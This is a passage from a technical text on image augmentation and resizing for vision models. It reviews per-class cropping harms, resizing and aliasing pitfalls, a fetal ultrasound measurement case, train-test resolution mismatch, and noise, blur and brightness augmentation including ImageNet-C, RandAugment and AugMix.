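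Using a statistical test, Balestriero and colleagues found strong evidence that cropping failed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy in 4.5% of categories. The figure was 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the result depends heavily on network design. Weight decay, which penalises large weights much as noise does, can cause the same problem, and its figure for ResNet-50 was 30.3%.

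Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced much of the harm to ImageNet's labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when the picture shows several things or two category names mean the same thing. They rescored their networks with labels from a later project that let annotators accept several answers per picture. With the original labels, the strongest cropping left 83 categories more than four points below their best result at any cropping strength. With the new labels, only 37 categories fell that far, and none lost more than 11 points. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the worst result under the old labels and the best under the new ones.

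The new labels don't explain all the losses. Kirichenko and colleagues examined which categories the networks confused more often as cropping became stronger, and divided the confusions among the worst-affected categories into four types:

| Type of confusion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
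| Practically the same category | "sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Cropping can make different categories look alike. A tight crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". Suppose training produces 400 such crops from car photographs and 300 close-ups from wheel photographs. If they look the same, the loss is lowest when the model gives "car" a probability of 57%, so it answers "car" for all of them, including the 300 from wheel photographs.

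Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped could make this worse. If only 200 of them show a close-up of a wheel, the probability of "car" rises to 67%. Cropping the car photographs less severely works better. If only 100 of the car photographs show a wheel alone, compared with 300 wheel photographs, the model gives "wheel" a probability of 75%.

This may explain why a remedy that Balestriero and colleagues tried didn't work. They cropped only the categories that benefited, and the others lost accuracy just as before. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the other side of each confusion instead. They picked the 50 categories that the networks named wrongly more often as cropping became stronger, and gave each its own strength, chosen to minimise its false alarms and misses together. The other 950 kept the strongest cropping. The second column of results covers the 50 categories that cropping harmed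 most, which are a different set:

| Cropping in training | All categories | The 50 most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop 8% for every category | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Smallest crop 60% for every category | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| No random crops for harmed categories | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Own strength for 50 often wrongly named categories | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The remedy recovered 2.4 points of accuracy on the harmed categories and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. Milder cropping for every category would have recovered 5.2 points but lowered the average by 2.1. The 2.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues counted errors on the same ImageNet test images they used to measure accuracy. Choosing a strength for each category also requires several training runs at different strengths.

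A less demanding precaution is to train one extra model with milder augmentation and compare the two models' misses and false alarms for each category, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. A model that identifies products on shop shelves could have the same problem with multipacks. If a crop from a picture of a six-pack shows one can but keeps the label "six-pack", the model may start to label single cans as six-packs. The average score would barely change even as these errors increased.

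## Resizing images to a fixed input

The random resized crop ends by resizing the image to the model's input size. After deployment, images usually need resizing too, because cameras rarely produce frames of the shape a model accepts. Unlike augmentation, resizing therefore alters nearly every image the model receives.

### Four ways to fit a widescreen frame

The shop-shelf recipe resizes images from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 640 by 640, which shrinks the width by a factor of 3 and the height by a factor of 1.69. A package that looks square in the original frame therefore becomes 1.78 times taller than it is wide.

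Centre cropping shrinks the frame evenly until its shorter side fits, here to 1138 by 640 pixels, and keeps only the middle 640 columns. Letterboxing shrinks the frame evenly until its longer side fits, here to 640 by 360 pixels, and fills the rest of the input with two blank bars, each 140 pixels high. Tiling cuts the full-size frame into 640-pixel squares, three across and two down, and runs the model on each one.

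| Method | A package of 90 by 90 pixels becomes | Share of the frame kept | Blank share of the input | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 30 by 53 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Centre cropping | 53 by 53 | 56% | 0% | 1 |
| Letterboxing | 30 by 30 | 100% | 44% | 1 |
| Tiling | 90 by 90 | 100% | 0% | 6 |

Stretching keeps as much horizontal detail as letterboxing and more vertical detail, and it fills the whole input. If every training image has the same shape as the frames in use, stretching makes packages look taller by the same proportion in both.

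Stretching images to a square distorts objects differently in training and in use if the original images have different shapes. Suppose workers photograph the training shelves with phones held upright, at 1080 by 1920 pixels. Stretching those photographs to a square makes a square package 1.78 times wider than tall, while stretching images from the shop's widescreen camera makes the same package 1.78 times taller than wide. The package's proportions therefore differ by a factor of 1.78², or about 3.2, between training and use. The random resized crop changes proportions by a factor of at most 1.33 either way, which is far too little to cover that difference.

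Tiling takes six times as much computing, and the tile borders cut through packages. The two rows overlap by 200 pixels, so a package that one row cuts off may be whole in the other. The three columns fit the width exactly without overlapping, so making them overlap would require a fourth column.

### What stretching did to a medical measurement

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured how much changing an image's shape can harm a model's performance. Their small network outlines the head in an ultrasound image of a fetus. Software then fits an ellipse to the outline and calculates the circumference, which doctors use to estimate how far along a pregnancy is. They trained the network on about 800 images from HC18, a public benchmark from a Dutch hospital, after cropping them to 768 by 512 pixels.

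Gao and colleagues then ran the network on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The frames are 987 pixels wide and 1424 high. Stretching one to 768 by 512 shrinks the height 2.8 times and the width only 1.3 times, which flattens the head by a factor of about 2.2. They compared stretching with letterboxing and with a two-pass method, which finds the head in a letterboxed image, crops a window of the network's input shape around it from the full-resolution frame, and runs the network again on the crop.

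| Test images | Average error |
|---|---|
| HC18 images held out of training | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld images, stretched | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld images, letterboxed | 16.59 mm |
| Handheld images, two-pass method | 16.12 mm |

The average head in the study measured 312 mm around, so the error with stretching was about 16%. The network under-measured every head. Gao and colleagues undo the stretch before they fit the ellipse, so the flattened shape alone doesn't explain the low measurements. The network must have outlined too little of the head.

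The training augmentation didn't protect against the fault, because flips, rotations of up to 30 degrees and scaling by 0.85 or 1.15 all keep the head's proportions. The benchmark couldn't reveal the fault either. Its cropped images already had the network's 3:2 shape, so stretching and letterboxing are the same calculation for them, and code that stretched every image would have got the same excellent score as code that letterboxed.

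Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the benchmark and the handheld probe to preprocessing, but their own figures put the share at about 70%, since changing the resize removed 33 of the 47 mm. Further training on handheld images lowered the error by at most 1.37 mm, with 16 images, which could be chance.

Part of the remaining 16 mm error arises because the reference measurement came from a different machine on the same day. Against hand tracings of the handheld images, the error was 10.48 mm, although the person tracing was not an expert and could see the hospital's measurement. The analysis covers only 18 patients from one clinic, after the team excluded ten whose records didn't match their images. This sample is large enough to distinguish an error of 49 mm from one of 16 mm, but too small to distinguish letterboxing from the two-pass method.

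### Keeping the whole scene or keeping the detail

Centre cropping does little harm on ImageNet, where most objects are large and near the middle, but it can do a lot of harm when the whole image matters. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares two ways of preparing pictures of cuneiform, an ancient script made of wedge-shaped marks. A ResNet-18 classified 58.72% of signs correctly when it received each sign whole, and 33.99% with random resized crops and flips in training and centre crops in testing. Cutting off a few wedges or mirroring a sign could make it look like another. The experiment changed cropping and flipping together, so it doesn't show which did more damage.

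For some tasks, fitting an image to the model's input size changes the correct answer. In *Charm*, Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2025) trained models to predict how attractive people find a photograph, which depends partly on its composition and proportions. Their method avoids cropping and distortion by keeping some patches of a large photograph at full resolution and shrinking the others. On AVA, a large set of rated photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.734 to 0.779.

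A developer has to choose between the whole scene and the fine detail when a single input can't hold both. Hakoshima, Tobino and Nakajima (2026), in *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition*, compared the two options on microscope images of activated sludge, the clumps of bacteria that treatment plants use to clean sewage. They photographed three sludge samples more than 300 times each and trained models to tell which sample an image showed. For testing, they either shrank the central 1216 by 1216 pixels to the input size, which keeps the field of view, or cut a square of the input size from the centre, which keeps the resolution.

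Shrinking the image to keep its field of view was more accurate than cropping a full-resolution square in most of the 48 combinations of model, input size and training method. In the exceptions, accuracy was already close to 100%. With an input of 256 pixels, the crop covered an area 158 micrometres wide, against 747 for the shrunken image, and some clumps were over 700 micrometres across. Hakoshima and colleagues also found that most of the information in these images was in coarse patterns, perhaps because the camera records finer detail than the microscope's lens can resolve.

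The comparison slightly favours shrinking. Training used random resized crops, and with PyTorch's default range even the smallest crop is about 420 pixels wide, so resizing it to 256 shrinks the clumps by a factor of at least 1.6. The full-resolution test squares were not shrunk, so their clumps appeared larger than any in training. At the bigger input sizes of 672 and 896 pixels, the test scale falls inside the training range, so this mismatch can't explain the whole result. Hakoshima and colleagues expect the opposite for tasks that depend on texture, such as spotting microscopic animals in the sludge. In a shop, finding products probably needs a view of the whole shelf, while telling two flavours apart by their small print needs full resolution.

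### False patterns from shrinking

Shrinking an image always loses detail, and careless shrinking also adds patterns, called aliasing, that the scene doesn't contain. Letterboxing shrinks the widescreen frame by a factor of three. At that scale, one-pixel stripes with alternating values of 0 and 240 are too fine for the smaller image to show, so the best result is an even grey of 120.

Bilinear interpolation, a common resizing method, sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the old pixels around the matching point in the original image. Some software averages over the same small neighbourhood however much it shrinks the image. When it shrinks an image by a factor of three, for example, each matching point falls exactly on one old pixel, and the software ignores the two pixels between that one and the next one it uses. Other software widens the neighbourhood in proportion to the shrinking,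 a technique called antialiasing.

| How the software shrinks the row | Result |
|---|---|
| Bilinear, fixed neighbourhood | 240, 0, 240, 0 |
| Plain average of each three pixels | 80, 160, 80, 160 |
| Bilinear, neighbourhood three times as wide | 133, 107, 133, 107 |

The fixed neighbourhood produces stripes at full contrast and three times their real width. The widened neighbourhood reduces the contrast to a ninth, leaving a nearly even grey. Barcodes, fine print and wire baskets all contain patterns like this.

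### Why two libraries resize the same image differently

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that when shrinking an image, the Python library Pillow widened the neighbourhood of input pixels used to compute each output pixel, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch by default did not. They shrank the same face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels with different libraries and compared the results by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two image collections are in the features a neural network extracts. Identical collections have an FID of 0.

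Photographs shrunk with Pillow's bilinear filter had an FID of 0.64 against the same photographs shrunk with its bicubic filter. The FID was 4.36 with PyTorch's bilinear filter, 4.34 with TensorFlow's, and 7.43 when resizing kept single pixels instead of blending them. Artificial faces from the StyleGAN2 generator scored 2.98 against the real photographs, so by this measure, switching libraries changed the photographs more than replacing them with generated faces did. Saving 256-pixel versions as JPEG files at Pillow's default quality gave an FID of about 21, although the pictures looked the same to a person. FID doesn't measure accuracy, so these figures don't show how many answers a classifier would get wrong.

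Image libraries still resize differently in 2026. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shrank 50 photographs from 2047 to 255 pixels, once directly and once in five steps. An ideal method would give the same image both ways. With Pillow's Lanczos filter, 2% of ResNet-18's answers differed between the two versions. The figure was 17% with Pillow's bilinear filter, between 21% and 30% with three OpenCV methods, and 34% with scikit-image's cubic method.

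Shocher had no labels for these photographs, so the test measures stability, not accuracy. Random noise of the same size changed about as many answers, and often more, so ResNet-18 is sensitive to many kinds of small pixel changes. The result is still relevant to real datasets because teams often shrink images twice. Training software shrinks the SKU-110K photographs, for example, after the dataset's makers have already shrunk them once. When a shop camera sends full frames straight to the model, they are shrunk only once.

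Programs that resize images by the same rule give almost the same result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, compares a hand-written bilinear transformation with OpenCV's version and finds a largest difference of 1 grey level out of 255, caused by rounding. But it is hard to ensure that the rules match. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, runs several libraries with antialiasing switched off, and notes that they may also differ in rounding and in how they choose crops. If no random crop fits, its Pillow code resizes the whole image, whereas PyTorch falls back on a central crop.

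A shift of less than a pixel can affect a model that compares two images. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a model that finds damaged buildings by comparing images taken before and after a disaster. After its developers moved it to a small on-board computer, its detection score fell by 3.24 points, while the other models they moved the same way lost less than 0.4. They suspect that the two versions followed different conventions when resampling the network's internal maps to align the two images.

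A simple safeguard is to use the same resizing code everywhere. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes a system that does this for pictures of letters. In both testing and the finished service, one shared function pads each picture to a square, shrinks it to 224 pixels and prepares it for the model.

### Objects look smaller at test time

Objects can appear at different sizes in training and in use even when the resizing code is identical. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how much larger random crops make objects look in training than in testing.

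Take a square picture with sides of L pixels and an object r pixels wide. In training, the random resized crop cuts out a square with sides of σL, where σ is a random number, and resizes it to 224 pixels. The object's width becomes

r × 224 / (σL)

In testing, the software shrinks the whole picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. The object's width becomes

r × 256 / L

Dividing the second width by the first gives

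size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224 = 1.14σ

The crop's share of the picture's area is σ², which ranges evenly from 8% to 100%. (One formula in the paper prints σ where the area needs σ².) So σ lies between 0.28 and 1, and its average is

(2/3) × (1 − 0.08^1.5) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by 1.14 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues report as 0.80. On average, an object therefore looks about a fifth narrower in testing than in training. It looks less than a third as wide in testing as it does in the smallest training crops.

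The obvious remedy is to enlarge the test images. Dividing 224 by 0.81 gives 277 pixels. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at several sizes:

| Size of test images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The network did best at 288 pixels, a size it had never trained on and close to the one the calculation suggests. Some of the gain may come from the extra detail in larger images.

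Accuracy falls again at larger sizes partly because the network, just before its classification layer, averages each feature over a grid of positions that grows with the image. The grid is 7 by 7 for an image of 224 pixels, 14 by 14 at 448 and 2 by 2 at 64. An average over 196 positions varies less than an average over 49, so the classification layer receives values unlike those it trained on.

Touvron and colleagues fixed this with a short second round of training at the larger size, using the test-time resizing. They adjusted only the classification layer and the last batch normalisation layer, which rescales the features before the averaging. Accuracy reached 79.0% at 384 pixels. A network trained at 128 pixels and adjusted the same way scored 77.1% at 224, matching one trained at 224 throughout while using slightly less computing time.

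Another remedy is to train on several sizes at once. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, gave one network separate normalisation layers for each size. A ResNet-18 trained on 224-pixel and 96-pixel images together was 1.6 points more accurate at 224 and 0.8 points less accurate at 96 than networks trained on one size each. The mismatch in object size would explain both differences. Objects look smaller in the 96-pixel copies, so adding these makes the training set more like the 224-pixel test images, while adding the 224-pixel copies makes it less like the 96-pixel test images.

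### Very small inputs and newer models

Those remedies date from 2019 and 2020, and they don't suit every current model. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, studied cameras that protect birds at wind farms, where a distant eagle may be only a few tens of pixels wide. He used 12,519 images of six species of birds of prey and shrank them to 14 different sizes. One procedure enlarged the shrunken test images back to 224 pixels and gave them to a model trained at 224. The other trained a new model directly on the small images. Nishikawa repeated the training 30 times for each combination. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from training at the small size:

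| Model | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +47.8 | +33.2 | +19.6 | +3.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | +25.4 | +3.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2-L | +11.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| DINOv3-L | +7.0 | −10.7 | −5.8 | −0.9 |

At 16 pixels, ResNet-50 rose from 23.9% to 71.7%, where guessing would give 17%. DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L, large vision transformers that learned from unlabelled images before Nishikawa trained them on birds, mostly did better with enlarged images. Nishikawa suggests that training on tiny images may damage what these models had already learned, but didn't test this.

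The number of patches could also matter. A vision transformer divides its input into square patches. If these are 16 pixels wide, a 32-pixel image contains only four, while the same image enlarged to 224 pixels contains 196. The two procedures differ in both patch count and training, so the table shows which one works better for each model, but not why.

### Vision-language models

Many vision-language models no longer resize every picture to one small square. Some split the picture into tiles and add a small copy of the whole picture. Others accept the picture at its own size and divide it into patches, often 14 pixels wide. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 10,500 such patches, compared with about 1,100 after shrinking to 640 by 360. Because every patch requires more computation, these models still shrink pictures above a size limit.

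Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested how stable such models are when an image changes size but its content stays the same. They put 1,000 questions about pictures to ten open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Then they enlarged the pictures by factors of 1.5 to 6, or placed them on a larger white canvas. The table shows what share of its originally correct answers each model kept, averaged over the sizes, with the picture in the centre of the canvas:

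| Model | Picture enlarged | White space on all sides | White space along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 78% | 72% | 57% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89% | 71% | 52% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost about a third of its correct answers on enlarged images, although enlarging an image removes nothing from it. Of the four models, Pixtral handled enlargement best and one-sided padding worst, so a model's performance on one change is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

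Padding along one axis adds fewer patches than padding on all sides, but it hurt performance more, especially for Llama and Pixtral. Schild and de Melo conclude that the long, thin shape causes this, because the models encode the position of each patch and probably had little training on such shapes. White space by itself seems harmless, since every model improved when they painted the irrelevant parts of large pictures white.

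The position of the picture also mattered. With white space along one axis, LLaVA-1.5 kept 72% of its correct answers when the picture was in the centre and 59% when it was in the top left corner. Letterboxing software can centre the picture or put all the blank space on one side, so a developer should check that training and deployment place it the same way.

Changing the size or padding also turned wrong answers into right ones. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the original questions wrong, but it got only 11.4% wrong in every version of the picture. Schild and de Melo take this as evidence that few errors come from real limits in reasoning. But chance accounts for some of the corrected answers. A model that guesses among four options gets at least one answer right in ten independent tries 94% of the time, so answering a question correctly in some versions doesn't necessarily mean the model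 can solve it.

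## Changing brightness, blur and noise

Photometric augmentation changes only the pixel values, unlike cropping, rotating and resizing. It alters a finished file, after the lens, sensor and camera software have produced it. Real changes in lighting, focus and movement happen earlier in that process, so augmentation only partly imitates them.

### Brightness and exposure

To change brightness, the software multiplies every pixel value p by one random factor a and clips the result to the range a file can hold:

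new value = min(255, a × p)

For the 25% range in the shop-shelf recipe, a lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so a pixel of 128 ends up between 96 and 160. A pixel of 220 multiplied by 1.25 would be 275, so the software stores the maximum, 255.

In a camera, a change in lighting or exposure changes the amount of light the sensor collects. Only afterwards does the camera turn that amount into a pixel value, using a tone curve that spreads out the darker tones. In the common sRGB standard, all but the darkest pixel values correspond to

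light = ((p/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

as a share of the brightest light the file can show. The following calculation is simplified, because real cameras add their own contrast curves, colour corrections and noise reduction. A mid-grey pixel of 128 stands for 21.6% of the maximum light. Half of that is 10.8%, which the curve turns into a pixel value of about 92. One stop less light therefore multiplies mid-grey by 0.72.

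| Original pixel | Half the light | Software with a factor of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 22 |
| 128 | 92 | 92 |
| 240 | 176 | 173 |

A single factor imitates this darkening fairly well, but the recipe covers less than one stop either way. Darkening mid-grey by 25% corresponds to losing 0.88 stops of light, and brightening it by 25% corresponds to gaining 0.70. The classifiers that Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested already performed best within about two stops of good exposure. Covering two stops either way would take factors from about 0.51 to 1.87.

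Software also can't restore detail that the camera failed to record. By the same calculation, doubling the light pushes every pixel above about 188 to the maximum of 255, which can erase the print on a white package. Multiplying the over-exposed picture by 0.72 turns the package an even grey of 184 but doesn't bring back the print.

Automatic exposure often keeps photographs taken in dim places from coming out dark. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the side effects of each adjustment the camera can make. A higher ISO can add noise, a slower shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. A photograph taken in a dim aisle may therefore have normal brightness but a lot of noise and blur, which darkening a sharp photograph doesn't imitate.

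### Blur

To blur an image, the software replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and applying it at every position is a convolution. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row

0, 0, 0, 240, 240, 240

becomes

0, 0, 60, 180, 240, 240

and the sharp edge turns into a ramp. The usual Gaussian blur gives a pixel at a horizontal distance u and a vertical distance v a weight proportional to

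exp(−(u² + v²) / (2s²))

where s sets the strength. The weights depend only on distance, so the blur is the same in every direction.

Motion blur smears an object along its direction of travel. A package crossing the frame at 600 pixels per second smears over 10 pixels if the shutter is open for 1/60 of a second. If the package moves sideways, its vertical edges blur and its horizontal edges stay sharp. The recipe's blur of up to 2.5 pixels softens both kinds of edge slightly.

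Poor focus also varies with distance, so a camera may show the shelf sharply and a shopper in front of it softly, whereas the software blurs both equally. Finally, a lens mixes light before the camera applies its tone curve. Halfway across a blurred edge between black and white, the camera records about 188, while software that averages pixel values gives 128.

### Noise

Developers commonly use two kinds of artificial noise. Gaussian noise, which acts as a penalty on large weights, adds a separate random number to every pixel. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, replaces randomly chosen pixels with extreme values such as black or white. The shop-shelf recipe also replaces pixels, and at its 5% limit it overwrites about 20,500 of the 409,600 pixels in a 640 by 640 image.

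Camera noise comes partly from light itself, which arrives as separate particles called photons. If a pixel should collect N photons, the actual count typically differs from N by about √N. The error is about 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, so noise is stronger relative to the image in dim light. Raising the ISO amplifies both the image and the noise. This noise affects every pixel but is most visible in the shadows, whereas Gaussian noise of a fixed strength is equally strong in bright and dark areas. The camera's noise reduction and file compression then smear the noise into blotches, so errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent.

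### ImageNet-C

Researchers have mostly measured robustness to such changes with computed corruptions. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of synthetic corruption to ImageNet's test images, each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Corruptions |
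|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (which imitates the randomness of photons), impulse |
| Blur | poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion, fast zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, local stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one type of corruption, the corruption error is

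(sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning that its error on corrupted images was on average 76.7% of AlexNet's. Much of this advantage came from its higher accuracy in general, since its error on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the increase in error that the corruptions caused, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet.

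"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 test corruptions but allows other distortions and ordinary crops and flips. The test is meant to show how well a network handles degradations it wasn't trained on.

### Training on one kind of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several image distortions. Each network classified images with the distortion it had trained on more accurately than people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

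The networks did badly on distortions they had not been trained on. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance, about 6%, on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise did similarly badly on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion but one. A single network could reach high accuracy on all eight distortions it trained on, but only 11–14% on the noise type left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The noise was strong, and the uniform noise was added to greyscale images at 30% of their normal contrast, so robustness might transfer better with milder noise.

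In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that training with Gaussian noise helped more widely. It improved results on all the noise types in CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of the benchmark, and on many of the blurs. One possible reason is that they added Gaussian noise of random strength, from almost none upwards, to every pixel, whereas salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels unchanged. Neither experiment tests this explanation. If it is right, overwriting 5% of the pixels would prepare the shop-shelf model poorly for grainy pictures taken in a dim aisle.

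### Fine detail against broad tones

Training with noise also has a drawback, which Yin and colleagues explain in terms of frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves, or low frequencies, make up broad areas of light and dark, and rapid waves, or high frequencies, make up edges and fine texture. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it mainly obscures fine detail, and blur removes that detail. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect the broad tones.

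Networks can use both coarse colour and fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% with fine detail that people could hardly see.

Training with noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network relies more on broad tones and makes more errors when those change. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial attacks. When they added only very low-frequency noise to the test images, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. With high-frequency noise, the two specially trained networks did far better. On the strongest contrast change, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. A network that received every image through a blurring filter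 also did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast.

According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), augmentation that acts on high frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail, considerably reduces accuracy on clean images.

The obvious remedy would be to add low-frequency noise to the training images, but it failed. Yin and colleagues built noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse on fog itself:

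| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training with fog-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 5 (heaviest) | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Two changes can have the same frequencies and still look quite different. Fog, for example, washes a picture out, while random noise adds light and dark patches. The variety of changes in AutoAugment did help, improving accuracy on nearly every corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

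### RandAugment

AutoAugment needs a costly search for good combinations, usually with a small network on a small dataset. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, replaced the search with random choice. Their method has 14 operations, including rotation, shearing, shifting, brightness, contrast, sharpness and "leave unchanged", and two settings, N and M. For each training image, the software takes these steps:

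1. Draw one of the 14 operations, each with the same probability.
2. Apply it at strength M, on a scale that all the operations share.
3. Repeat until it has applied N operations.

With N = 2, there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences. A developer can find good values of N and M by training with a few combinations and keeping the best one, whereas AutoAugment's search space has about 10³² possibilities.

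The simpler method did at least as well as AutoAugment on ImageNet. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% with standard crops and flips to 77.6%, the same as with AutoAugment. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a larger network, from 84.0% to 85.0%, compared with 84.4% with AutoAugment. These are all in-distribution scores.

Cubuk and colleagues also found that the best strength depends on the network and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, wider networks and networks trained on more images did best with stronger changes. Small datasets gained more accuracy from augmentation than large ones, 3.0 points against 1.5 in one comparison, but at a lower strength. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong changes may leave too little usable signal when there are few images. A developer who copies M from an ImageNet recipe may therefore set it too high for a few thousand shelf photographs.

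### AugMix

Applying several operations in a row can make a picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, keep the variety but blend the results back towards the original. The software makes each altered image as follows:

1. Draw three operations at random and apply either the first, the first two or all three in sequence, each at a random strength.
2. Do this three times, always starting from the original image.
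3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and average the three results, pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and compute m × original + (1 − m) × average.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 160, 80 and 40 in the three results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 112. If m is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 112, or about 105.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, and changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

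AugMix also changes the loss. For every training image, the network processes the original and two altered versions, and gives three sets of category probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Their average is q. The loss is

l(p₁, y) + λ × ⅓ × [ KL(p₁, q) + KL(p₂, q) + KL(p₃, q) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each category's probability in the first set by the logarithm of its ratio to that category's probability in the second, then adds up the results. The second part of the loss, without λ, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three sets of probabilities are the same. λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes differences between them.

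For example, suppose there are two categories and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one altered version and 0.6 on the other. The average is 0.8. The three divergences from this average are 0.037, 0.037 and 0.105, and their mean is about 0.06, so the penalty is about 0.06 × λ. Only the original image is compared with its label. The network just has to give similar answers for the altered versions, which is a weaker requirement than in ordinary augmentation, where altered images are also compared with the label.

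On ImageNet, ResNet-50's error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4% with AugMix, and its mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 68.4. The score improved for all 15 corruptions, including the noise types, fog and contrast, so AugMix avoided the trade-off that comes with training on noise. To find out which parts matter, Hendrycks and colleagues added them one at a time to a network trained on CIFAR-10:

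| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard crops and flips | 26.9% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% |
| Random chains and the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Chains blended as in AugMix, without the consistency loss | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Most of the gain came from varied operations alone.

The ImageNet result depends on the training setup. The AugMix network was trained for 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number for ResNet-50, which may account for some of its gain. The baseline's corruption error of 80.6 is also 3.9 points worse than that of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, although the two networks have the same error on clean images. In Yoo and Yoon's later experiments, AugMix barely reduced the error on corrupted ImageNet.

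### Real photographs under many camera settings

ImageNet-C degrades photographs after they are taken. To test changes in the camera itself, Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen in a darkened room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off. For each picture and lighting condition, they took five shots with automatic exposure and either 27 or 64 with manual settings, for a total of 202,000.

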